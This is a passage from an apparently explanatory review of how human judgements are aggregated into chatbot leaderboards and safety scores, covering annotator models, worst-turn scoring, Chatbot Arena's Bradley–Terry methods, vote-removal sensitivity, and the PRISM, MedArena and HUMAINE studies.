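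In a test on medical summaries, majority vote ranked one system first, while the other two methods ranked a different system first. But the test had two annotators and only four to eight summaries per system, and STABLEVAL's ranking was the least stable of the three.

### When a consistent minority looks like error

The main objection to these methods is that they can discount an annotator who is right but outnumbered. In the opening example, suppose annotator 1 is the only one of the three who recognises a particular slur, and model A used it in 12 responses. Annotator 1 was right to flag all 12, but Dawid–Skene treats the flags as false alarms and gives A a perfect score. The method judges an annotator's reliability only by the other annotators' labels, so it cannot distinguish a view that few of them share from carelessness. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that such models could hide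 genuine minority views. As with z-scores, higher stability does not protect against this kind of consistent bias.

STABLEVAL estimated one ConvAbuse annotator's accuracy at 52% and the best annotator's at 80%. All eight annotators were gender studies students who had gone through several rounds of labelling and discussion. Cercas Curry and colleagues consider abuse subjective, so they deliberately didn't force the students to agree. The 52% estimate doesn't show whether that student was careless or had a different idea of abuse.

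In defence of these methods, a majority vote would also have discarded annotator 1's flags, and annotators in the minority are sometimes mistaken. Oesterling and colleagues found that some annotators in the DICES data had called conversations unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, even when the chatbot's reply was fine. The instructions were to judge the reply, so treating those flags as errors is reasonable. Other annotators flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't clearly cover those cases, so the remedy is to clarify the instructions rather than lower those annotators' weight.

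These cases differ in the content of the flagged responses, which a confusion matrix doesn't record. Before deciding how to treat the flags, evaluators can read a sample of the responses that only one annotator or group flagged. They can also publish each group's flag rate beside the combined score. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that a response counts as unsafe if it is unsafe under any group's rules. This any-flag rule for groups has the same weakness as an any-flag rule for people, because adding a group can raise the unsafe rate but can't lower it.

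### Severity and the worst turn

Even when all annotators agree, a flag rate counts a rude joke the same as instructions for making a weapon. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese safety questions, reports a separate rate for highly actionable violations.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Highly actionable violations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 12.9% | 5.9% |
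| Kimi-K2.5 | 28.4% | 18.6% |

Kimi's unsafe rate is 2.6 times Qwen's, but its rate of highly actionable violations is 4.4 times Qwen's, so the unsafe rate alone understates the difference between the two models.

The benchmark leaves disputed responses out of these rates, which can make a model with many borderline answers look safer. If a model has 80 safe responses, 10 unsafe ones and 10 disputed ones, its unsafe rate is 11% without the disputed responses and 20% if they all count as unsafe.

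Averaging over turns can also hide the worst moments of a conversation. Suppose two models each hold ten conversations of ten turns and give ten bad responses, so both have a flag rate of 10%. The first model's bad responses could all fall in one conversation, leaving nine clean, while the second model gives one bad response in every conversation.

*UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a software toolkit for testing models in conversations, can score a conversation by the average of its turn scores or by the lowest one. Its comparison of these rules uses Multi-IF, a test of whether models follow instructions over several turns. When a turn contains several instructions, the toolkit can also average their scores or take the lowest. The scoring is automatic, so the comparison shows how the rules affect scores, not how people would judge the models.

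| Model | Average instruction, average turn | Average instruction, worst turn | Worst instruction, worst turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 81.7% | 68.6% | 47.5% |
| GLM-5 | 52.6% | 25.9% | 7.1% |

The researchers attribute such falls to models following instructions inconsistently, but some of the effect is arithmetic. If one model passes 95% of turns and another 80%, and turns are independent, the first gets through three turns without a failure 86% of the time and the second 51%. The gap grows from 15 points to 35, although neither model is less consistent than its pass rate implies. Longer conversations lower the scores further, so worst-turn scores are comparable only between conversations of similar length.

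The rankings on Multi-IF were mostly stable, but two leading models swapped places. When scores were averaged over instructions and taken from the worst turn, GPT-5.4 led Gemma-4-31B by 75.5% to 75.0%. When the worst instruction was used instead of the average, Gemma led by 55.8% to 55.4%. Both gaps are too small to establish which model is better.

Testing only the first reply can miss later violations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) counts a check as violated if a model fails it in any reply. Across 15 models, the ranking by violations in first replies had a correlation of 0.73 with the ranking over whole conversations, so some models ranked differently on the two measures.

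Scoring a conversation by its worst turn makes sense when one failure can do serious harm. For a chatbot that recommends films, this method would give too much weight to a single dull reply. It also lets one mistaken flag give a whole conversation a bad score.

### From human labels to a published violation rate

Companies that publish safety results make the same choices, but their reports don't always explain them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a study in which psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 responses to users in distress. Depending on the topic, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it combined their labels when they differed.

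With that much disagreement, the choice of rule could matter a great deal. Suppose two clinicians judge every response, disagree on 25% of them, and have an average flag rate of 30%. The undesired rate is then 42.5% if one flag is enough and 17.5% if both must agree. Either rule could give the larger reduction between two models. A relative reduction also doesn't show how high the rates are, since a fall from 50% to 30.5% and one from 5% to 3.05% are both 39% reductions.

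*Command A* (2025), from the AI company Cohere, describes its method in more detail. Three specialist annotators label each response in a reference set, but Cohere uses their labels mainly to check an automatic judge. Cohere uses the judge to measure the share of unsafe responses in each category of harm, then publishes the average of those shares, weighting every category equally. A model that gives unsafe answers to 20% of the prompts in one of five categories, and to none in the others, would score 4%. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) also reports using another model to grade whether responses to harmful requests were proper refusals.

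*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tests AI agents on business tasks. Software flags runs that match a pattern of misconduct, and a person then reads each flagged run and decides whether it contains a violation. This review removes false alarms but can't catch violations that the software missed. For cases that the patterns didn't settle, the researchers wrote additional rulings and applied them to every model. One ruling reclassified 33 runs by nine models as violations and raised the violation rate for Claude Opus 5.5 from 17% to 22%, with no change in the model's behaviour.

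## Re-analyses of public chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot Arena has published part of its voting data, so outside researchers can recompute its ranking and test how easily it changes. The site and the company behind it (formerly LMArena) are now both called Arena. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. The public releases are far smaller and mostly cover models from 2023 to 2025, so they are more useful for studying the scoring method than for choosing a chatbot today.

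### How Arena collects and scores votes

After a user votes on two anonymous answers, Arena reveals the models' names and draws new models for the next response (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking (Arena, *FAQ*).

Since May 2026, the ranking has also included votes from conversations with a single model. The site turns 10% of these conversations into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two biases in these votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena corrects for each bias by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry fit. These votes also come with longer and harder prompts, so including them slightly changes what the score measures.

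Before fitting the scores, Arena caps the number of votes on the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity and votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* confirms that the site deliberately shows the best models more often than others. In July 2025, Arena improved the reweighting that offsets uneven pairings. The new weights widened the confidence intervals, the ranges of plausible values around each score. Arena previously calculated these intervals by bootstrapping, recomputing the scores on many random resamples of the votes. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computing.

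Each model has a raw rank, which is simply its place in the order of scores, and a rank spread. If $L_m$ and $U_m$ are the lower and upper ends of model $m$'s interval, Arena defines the ends of the spread as

$$\text{best}_m = 1 + \#\{k : L_k > U_m\}, \qquad \text{worst}_m = 1 + \#\{k \neq m : U_k > L_m\}.$$

The best rank, which Chiang and colleagues used as a model's only rank, is the rank model $m$ would have if its score were at the top of its interval and every other model's score were at the bottom of its own. The worst rank uses the opposite ends of the intervals. In the example ranking that LMArena published with its software, Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval runs from 1118 to 1131, above all the others shown, so the model's spread is first place only. The runner-up's interval runs from 1082 to 1114, and that model's spread is second to sixth among the ten shown.

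Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, so it can call them tied even when one model's whole score interval lies above the other's. Suppose A's score interval is 1110 to 1120, B's is 1100 to 1112 and C's is 1095 to 1105. A's rank spread is first to second and C's is second to third, so A and C count as tied.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena counts a tied vote as half a win for each model, as LMSYS did.

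### Adjusting for style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or has more formatting. LMSYS (2024) introduced an adjustment for length, headers, bold text and lists. It adds the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\log\frac{p_{mk}}{1-p_{mk}} = \theta_m - \theta_k + \sum_f \beta_f x_f.$$

Here $x_f$ is the difference between the answers in feature $f$, and $\beta_f$ measures how much that feature affects votes. The fit estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together. If A and B win equally often, but A's answers are always longer by an amount that adds 0.25 to its log-odds of winning, the adjusted fit puts A's strength 0.25 below B's, or about 43 Elo points.

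The adjusted score predicts which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. This is useful if voters mistake length for quality, but it also lowers the score of a model whose longer answers contain details people want. The effect of style also varies by task, so in August 2025 Arena made the unadjusted score the default for its search leaderboard.

Some qualities, such as factual accuracy, are hard for voters to judge. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes an optional ranking that combines votes with the correctness of the claims in a model's answers. Arena also publishes provisional scores for new models until enough people have voted, using a program trained to predict human votes.

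### Two votes that decided first place

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to remove to change which model ranked first. Trying every combination is impractical, since a dataset of 57,477 votes contains about 1.65 billion pairs alone, so they used an approximation.

The researchers gave every vote a weight of 1, so removing a vote means reducing its weight to 0. They used calculus to find how fast the gap between two models' scores would change as each weight fell. They then removed the votes that, by this measure, did most to keep the leader ahead, and fitted the scores again without them. The search began with the models closest in score and stopped at the first reversal. Because the researchers refitted the scores exactly, every reversal they report is real, but the search can miss a smaller set of votes that would also reverse the order.

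Surprising results have the most influence. A vote pulls on the winner's strength in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the fitted probability of that result. A win with a fitted probability of 95% has a pull of 0.05, while an upset with a fitted probability of 5% has a pull of 0.95.

In the Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4-0125-preview ranked first and GPT-4-1106-preview second. Removing two votes reversed their order. Both votes were losses for GPT-4-1106-preview against much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. The table shows how many votes the researchers had to remove in each dataset.

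| Dataset | Judges | Votes removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

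Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's rankings are more robust because it has expert annotators and carefully designed questions. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because the top model was also fairly hard to displace when a language model did the judging. MT-Bench also has only six models, so a close rival at the top is less likely. Sports rankings can be fragile too, as removing 17 games from a dataset of 109,892 professional basketball games changed which team came first.

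### Worst-case removal and sampling error

Huang and colleagues chose the two votes whose removal would change the ranking most. Someone who removed two votes at random would have about one chance in 1.65 billion of choosing that pair. The result therefore doesn't mean that removing a typical pair of votes would reorder the leaderboard.

Sensitivity to worst-case vote removal is different from sampling error, and a ranking can have one problem without the other. Suppose A beats B in 51,000 of 100,000 votes. A's share is more than six standard errors above 50%, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet removing 2,001 of A's wins, about 2% of the votes, would put B ahead. Collecting a million votes with the same 51% share would reduce the standard error by about two thirds, but reversing the order would still take removing only about 2% of the votes.

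The lead that two votes reversed was tiny by either standard. If a model has 2,000 votes and $p(1-p)$ averages 0.2, removing one upset loss raises its strength by roughly $0.95/(2000\times0.2)$, or 0.4 Elo points. Removing two such votes therefore changes the score by less than one point, while the standard error is about nine. GPT-4-1106-preview had taken part in more comparisons than any other model, so a lack of votes for it didn't cause the reversal. The two models were so close that anyone who looked at the margins of error would already have treated them as tied.

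Ranking models by their confidence intervals doesn't completely remove the problem. In some of the datasets, a single model still held first place under this method, but lost its sole lead once the researchers removed a small share of the votes. Any rule with a cutoff has this weakness, because a model can fall just on one side of it.

Evaluators should not delete the influential votes just because they are unusual. The researchers used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, to inspect the two votes, and it judged that they differed from what a typical user would prefer. But a model that wins 95% of its comparisons with a weak rival should lose one in 20, and removing only those losses would make its score too high.

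### Careless and hostile votes

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) took about 55,000 publicly released Arena votes, treated them as correct, and replaced some with random votes. When 10% were random, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th place to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed in 21st.

Random votes favour no model. If 10% of votes are coin flips, a true win rate of 70% becomes $0.9\times70\% + 0.1\times50\% = 68\%$, and every other win rate also moves towards 50%. With enough votes, the order should stay mostly the same. The two models that changed places moved in opposite directions, as one would expect when noise affects models with similar scores. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes, so their scores were also less certain than those of models that appeared more often.

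Hostile votes distort the rankings more than careless ones because they all favour the same model and so don't cancel out. When they made up 10% of the data, each of the three models rose by at least four places. Extra honest votes would dilute the effect, unless hostile votes grew along with them. Nobody knows what share of real Arena votes is careless or hostile, so the experiment shows how much such votes could change the rankings, but not how wrong the leaderboard is.

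Evaluators can't simply discard people who disagree with the majority, because motivated judges also disagree. Zhao and colleagues had four motivated students judge answers to open-ended questions with no time limit. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Arena's filter looks for unusual patterns across a user's votes, which is more promising than checking single votes. But like the Dawid–Skene method, it could wrongly treat someone with consistent but rare preferences as careless.

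### Individual rankings and the overall ranking

If people have different tastes, each of them might need a different leaderboard. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tested this in *Personalized Benchmarking*, using an Arena dataset from 2023. Of the 13,383 users, they selected the 115 who had voted at least 25 times and ranked the 20 models separately for each. They compared each user's ranking with the overall ranking, leaving out models the user had never judged. The average rank correlation was 0.43 using Elo ratings and 0.04 using Bradley–Terry scores.

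The researchers conclude that a single ranking is misleading for most users, but the users they studied sent an average of only 59 different prompts each. Two of the 20 models answered each prompt, so a typical model appeared about $2\times59/20 \approx 6$ times per user. With so few votes, two people with identical tastes would get very different rankings.

A rough calculation shows how much noise to expect. Suppose all users agree, and the models' true strengths have a standard deviation of 100 Elo points. A strength estimated from $n$ votes has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{0.22n}$ on the $\theta$ scale, where 0.22 is a typical value of $p(1-p)$. For six votes, that is about 150 points, more than the true spread of the models. The expected correlation with the true strengths is then

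$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2+150^2}} \approx 0.55.$$

With three votes per model, the calculated correlation falls to 0.42. Many users cast about that many votes per model, because the minimum was 25 prompts and a few very active people raised the average. The calculation ignores ties and treats the opponents' strengths as known, so it probably understates the noise. Noise alone could therefore explain most or all of the gap between 0.43 and a perfect correlation.

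The Bradley–Terry figure of 0.04 is too low for this explanation, but differences in taste don't easily explain it either. Both methods used the same votes, and the Elo result shows that users share some preferences. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths individual rankings towards the overall one. But each user's Elo ratings depend only on that user's votes, so smoothing would pull the models towards equal scores, not towards other users' rankings.

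A more likely cause is that the Bradley–Terry fit is unstable with so little data. If all 20 models were equally good and each appeared in six votes without ties, nearly half of the users would have at least one model that won or lost every time. For those users, the fit has no finite solution, and the result depends on how the software handles such cases. Even so, a model with a perfect record should usually be a good one, so a correlation this close to zero may also indicate an error in the analysis.

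Two controls could separate noise from taste. One is to split each user's votes at random into two halves and rank the models from each half. If one user's two rankings agree no better than rankings from two different users, the data give no evidence of individual taste. The other is to keep the pairs that each user saw but draw the winners from the overall Bradley–Terry probabilities. This simulates 115 users with the same taste, and the correlations between their rankings would show how much disagreement noise alone produces.

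The paper has neither control. Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the average correlations differ from zero, but they should have compared them with the correlation that users with identical tastes would have. They also trained a program to predict a user's ranking from the topics and writing style of the user's prompts. Its average error for Elo ratings was 35% lower than the error from giving everyone the average ranking. This would be better evidence that users' tastes differ, but the researchers chose the program's design by its performance on the same 18 users they tested it on, which makes the improvement look larger than it is.

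### Similar models and Luce's axiom

Bradley–Terry scores can also be wrong about particular pairs of models, even with plenty of votes. The formula is a case of Luce's axiom, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available. If people choose A and B equally often, and evaluators add A2, an almost identical copy of A, the axiom keeps the odds between A and B even, so each option gets a third of the choices. In reality, A2 might take votes only from A, leaving A and A2 with 25% each and B with 50%.

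Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't test the axiom directly, but they can test whether odds multiply along a chain, as Bradley–Terry scores require. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) looked for failures of this rule in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes that had a winner. The two models' results against other models implied only 60.3%.

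To measure the effect across all pairs, the researchers multiplied the difference in strength by a factor $k$:

$$\log\frac{p_{mk'}}{1-p_{mk'}} = k\,(\theta_m-\theta_{k'}).$$

For unrelated models, $k=1$. Leaving out ties, the researchers estimated that $k$ is 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A $k$ of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

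Similar models may be easier to separate because they share strengths and weaknesses. Two versions of a model often do well or badly on the same prompts, contrary to the Bradley–Terry assumption of independence. This shared variation cancels out when people compare them, so a small difference in quality decides more of the votes. Consistent with this explanation, Bakshi and colleagues found that similar wording in answers was associated with larger values of $k$. Differences between voters could also produce this pattern, and the data are not enough to rule out that possibility.

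The size of the effect depends on how evaluators treat ties. Related models tie on 43% to 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Counting ties as half-wins, as Arena does, pulls related models' results towards 50%.

| Treatment of ties | Versions of one model | Sizes of one generation | Same company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Davidson's model | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
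| Ties as half-wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

A newer set of 135,634 votes gave factors of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17 without ties. Together, these factors differed significantly from 1, but the estimate for each kind of pair was uncertain. The main result is also less certain than its 1.8 million votes might suggest, because it includes only 17 pairs of versions and 49 pairs of sizes.

The effect hardly matters for the leaderboard as a whole. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and correcting the others moved no model by more than 8 Elo points and left the order within every related pair unchanged. The effect matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. On votes held back for testing, the usual scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even, which turns a true win rate of 66% into a prediction of roughly 65%.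 A company can avoid this error by comparing the two versions directly. The researchers calculate that about 260 votes would give the win rate to within three percentage points.

To test Luce's axiom, the researchers asked four language models to choose between two or three answers to each of 200 prompts. When the third answer came from a close relative of model A instead of an unrelated model, the odds of an outsider beating A rose by about 10% on average, so the relative took votes mainly from A. Within single prompts, the average rise was only about 3% and could have been due to chance. The difference may be because related models are strong on the same prompts, in which case each choice could follow the axiom even though the totals across prompts don't.

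If people behave similarly, two versions of a good model could split its supporters in studies where annotators pick one of several responses, and a less popular rival could come first. Pairwise votes avoid this problem.

### Three scoring rules on MedArena

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a similar site for clinicians, who ask their own medical questions and choose between two models' answers. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes, taking a median of 55 seconds over each. The paper reports Elo ratings, Bradley–Terry scores and win rates for the same ten models, along with a Bradley–Terry fit adjusted for style. The table shows each model's rank.

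| Model | Elo | Bradley–Terry | Win rate | Bradley–Terry, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 Sonar | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| o3-mini | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| o1 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
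| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Elo, Bradley–Terry and win rates give the same first two places but different full orders. Elo and Bradley–Terry order 5 of the 45 pairs of models differently, and win rates and Bradley–Terry order 3 differently. Most of these differences mean little, because the models in fifth to ninth place on Elo are nine points apart and most have a margin of error of about 25 points in each direction. Even at the top, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's lead over GPT-4o wasn't statistically significant.

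The change in last place has a clearer cause. Gemini 1.5 Flash has a Bradley–Terry score of 810, with a range from 576 to 951, but an Elo rating of 979. Every model starts with an Elo rating of 1000, and the researchers used a small step size of 4, so a loss to an equally rated opponent lowers a model's rating by only two points. A model with few votes therefore stays close to 1000 even if it loses most of them. Elo put Gemini 1.5 Flash above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though Claude had a slightly higher win rate. The wide Bradley–Terry range at least shows how little evidence there was for Gemini's score.

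Win rates depend on how researchers count ties and votes for neither answer. The ten published rates average 38%, but they should be closer to 50% if every vote had a winner. The researchers probably included votes without a winner in the total, so a model that often ties would look worse on win rate than under a rule that gives half a point for a tie. This may be why o3-mini is fifth on Bradley–Terry and seventh on win rate, although the strength of its opponents could also explain the difference.

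Wu and colleagues say that style doesn't significantly affect the rankings, because the scores with and without the adjustment have a correlation of 0.96. Yet in their tables, the adjustment moves GPT-4o past Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking into first place, with a 17-point lead that is again well within the margin of error. In the text, they also write that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is missing from the tables, moves from second place to first after the adjustment.

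The site offers clinicians a personal ranking once they have voted 20 times. With 12 models, each will have appeared about three times by then, so these rankings will mostly reflect chance.

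## Surveys of recruited participants

The people who run a public leaderboard know little about its voters, so they can't tell whether those voters resemble the people who will use the models. Researchers who recruit participants can ask about age, country and background first, then check whether different groups prefer different models.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for online studies. In late 2023, 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, all now obsolete. The British and American participants roughly matched their country's census for age, ethnicity and gender. In other countries, the researchers set quotas to recruit similar numbers of people from each world region.

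Participants held two conversations about anything they liked, two about something related to their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the first message of each conversation, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, so participants compared different models only in the first turn.

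### A ranking from a random walk

Kirk and colleagues converted the ratings into pairwise results. Four answers form six pairs, and the model with the higher rating won each pair unless the two ratings were within five points of each other. In that case, both models got a win and a loss. To help choose that margin, the researchers looked at 44 cases in which one person had rated identical answers. Those ratings differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8.

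The ranking method is based on a hypothetical person who uses one model and repeatedly considers switching. At each step, this person draws a challenger at random from the other 20 models. If the challenger wins, for example, 60% of its comparisons with the current model, the person switches with 60% probability. A model's score is the long-run share of steps the person spends with it.

Let $p_{mk}$ be the share of comparisons with model $k$ that model $m$ wins. In the long run, arrivals at each model must balance departures, so the scores $\pi_m$ satisfy

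$$\pi_m\sum_{k\neq m} p_{km} = \sum_{k\neq m}\pi_k\,p_{mk}.$$

On the right-hand side, a win over model $k$ counts in proportion to $k$'s own score, so beating a good model raises a model's score more than beating a bad one. An average win rate weights all opponents equally. If the win rates fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the scores are proportional to $e^{\theta_m}$ and both methods give the same order. For example, if the odds are 3 to 2 for A against B and 4 to 1 for B against C, the person spends 55% of the steps with A, 36% with B and 9% with C.

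The researchers also tried Elo ratings, a maximum-likelihood fit, average win rates, mean ratings and normalised ratings. The Kendall correlations between the resulting rankings ranged from 0.8 to 1.0. At a correlation of 0.8, two methods order one pair of models in ten differently. Most of the changes in rank were in the middle of the table. Raw and normalised ratings gave nearly the same ranking, probably because the study assigned models to people at random, as Ji and colleagues did.

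Normalising could still mislead anyone interested in how high or low the scores are. Kirk and colleagues point out that a person who rates everything low may be strict, or may belong to a community that all the models serve badly. Normalising removes the difference in both cases. Ratings vary widely between people. Eight people who said hello and got the same one-line greeting in reply gave it ratings from 21 to 100.

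### Samples of 100 people

To see how much the ranking depends on who takes part, the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people at random from 1,246 who had completed a balanced set of conversations. The scores varied so much between draws that any of the ten best models could plausibly have come first.

A group of 100 people is large for a human evaluation, but its comparisons were divided among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models. Such a group produced about 2,835 comparisons, or 14 per pair, compared with 168 per pair in the full sample. A win rate based on 14 comparisons has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Averaging over opponents reduces the error to roughly three points, since each model appeared in about 270 comparisons, but that is still enough to reorder models of similar quality. A study of two or three models would need far fewer people.

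The ranking also changed with the topic and the participants' region. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Relative to the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those from Africa. Some of these shifts are probably noise, because each region contributed only part of the sample. Comparing them with the shifts in random groups of the same size would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

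Another test used a small group's ratings to choose one model for everybody. The researchers drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the American sample, found the model each group rated highest on average, and looked up how the whole American sample had rated it. Smaller groups more often chose a model that the rest liked less. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the full sample than groups of 100 drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 white people made slightly better choices for the full sample but worse ones for its non-white members, which the overall average would not have shown.

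No model was the favourite in more than 45% of the American conversations in which it appeared, usually alongside three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. The 45% figure doesn't establish this, though it may be true, because people with identical tastes could also choose different models if the quality of answers varied from prompt to prompt. If the other three models were equally strong and Luce's axiom held, a model chosen 45% of the time out of four would win 71% of its pairwise comparisons.

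### Why PRISM and Arena ranked models differently

Fourteen of the models had also appeared on Chatbot Arena. Kirk and colleagues applied their random-walk method to both sets of votes, resampling each to 80 comparisons per pair so that uneven pairings couldn't affect the result. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, and open models such as Zephyr 7B did significantly better.

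The researchers suggest three possible reasons. PRISM participants asked about values and controversies, while Arena users more often asked for help with tasks such as coding. PRISM participants also came from more varied backgrounds, and they were paid, which may have affected their judgements. Because these differences occurred together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

The wording of the answers also affected their ratings. Kirk and colleagues estimated how the rating changed with each of several features, holding the others constant.

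| Feature of the answer | Change in rating (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 100 more characters | +2.7 |
| Numbered or bulleted list | +7.2 |
| Question mark at the end | +2.6 |
| Line breaks | −10.8 |
| Disclaimer, such as having no personal opinions | −2.3 |
| Name of the model or its maker | −3.6 |
| Refusal | −9.0 |

Together these features explained only about 6% of the variation in ratings. A list normally contains line breaks, and the two effects add up to −3.6, so the apparent positive effect of lists is misleading.

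The penalty for refusals could help explain why cautious models did badly on controversial topics. The paper also reports that in conversations where at least one model refused, participants chose a model that hadn't refused 73% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if one of four models refuses, a participant choosing at random would pick one that hadn't refused 75% of the time.

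Another possible cause is that PRISM told every model to answer in 50 words or fewer. This kept length from dominating the ratings, but it would also have reduced the lead of any model that was better at giving detailed answers.

### HUMAINE and its participants

Prolific, a company that sells access to participants, later built its own larger survey, HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports results from 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain who compared 28 models. Prolific benefits if AI developers conclude that a good leaderboard needs carefully recruited voters. On its sales page, *Validate your AI models with real-world testing*, it offers them more than 200,000 people and over 300 filters for choosing among them. HUMAINE's votes are public, so outsiders can check the ranking.

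Each participant chose a topic and talked with two anonymous models at once. Petrova and colleagues sent each message the participant typed to both models to keep the comparison fair, but a follow-up message may refer to something only one of the models said. Ma and colleagues' test without a shared history has the same drawback. After at least three turns, the participant chose a winner or a tie, both overall and on each of four qualities: task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and safety.

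The researchers recruited from 22 groups, defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country. They aimed for similar numbers in every group, so that even small groups would have enough votes for their own ranking. As a result, supporters of a small party had far more influence on the raw totals than their share of the population would justify.

### Reweighting voters to match a population

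Post-stratification corrects this imbalance by giving each group the weight it has in the census. In the following invented example, 100 people compare models A and B, and younger people are over-represented.

| Group | Participants | Prefer A | Prefer B | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Older | 20 | 30% | 70% | 50% |

Model A wins the raw vote by 54 to 46, because $0.8\times60\% + 0.2\times30\% = 54\%$. Weighting the age groups by their shares of the population lowers A's support to $0.5\times60\% + 0.5\times30\% = 45\%$, so B wins even though nobody's preference has changed. B leads whenever older people make up more than a third of the population.

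The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise. Each older participant now counts four times as much as each younger one, so a few unusual older people could move the result. By a standard formula for unequal weights, these 100 people provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones.

Reweighting also works only if the older participants resemble older people in general. People over 55 who do paid tasks online may be more comfortable with computers than others their age, and giving them more weight can't fix that. HUMAINE's weights cover age, ethnicity and politics but not gender or education.

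### From votes to a census-weighted score

Petrova and colleagues fit all the votes together with a hierarchical model, in which the estimates for different groups partly depend on one another. With 28 models and 22 groups, calculating win rates separately for each group would leave many estimates based on very few votes.

The fit starts by giving each model $m$ a baseline strength $\theta_m$. It then adds an adjustment for the voter's age group, another for ethnicity and another for politics, which together make $u_m$. For a particular voter, model $m$'s advantage over model $k$ is

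$$\eta = (\theta_m-\theta_k) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(u_m-u_k).$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps three adjustments together from having a larger typical size than one. A version of Davidson's model of ties turns the advantage into probabilities:

$$m\text{ wins} : k\text{ wins} : \text{tie} \;=\; e^{\eta} : e^{-\eta} : \nu.$$

The adjustments for all the groups on one axis, such as age, share a scale $\tau$, which the fit estimates from the votes. If age groups differ consistently across many models, $\tau$ is large and the age adjustments can be large; otherwise $\tau$ is small and the adjustments shrink towards zero. This method, called partial pooling, stops a handful of odd votes in one group from creating a large apparent difference. The fit starts from the cautious assumption that a typical adjustment would only turn an even contest into one of about 52 to 48.

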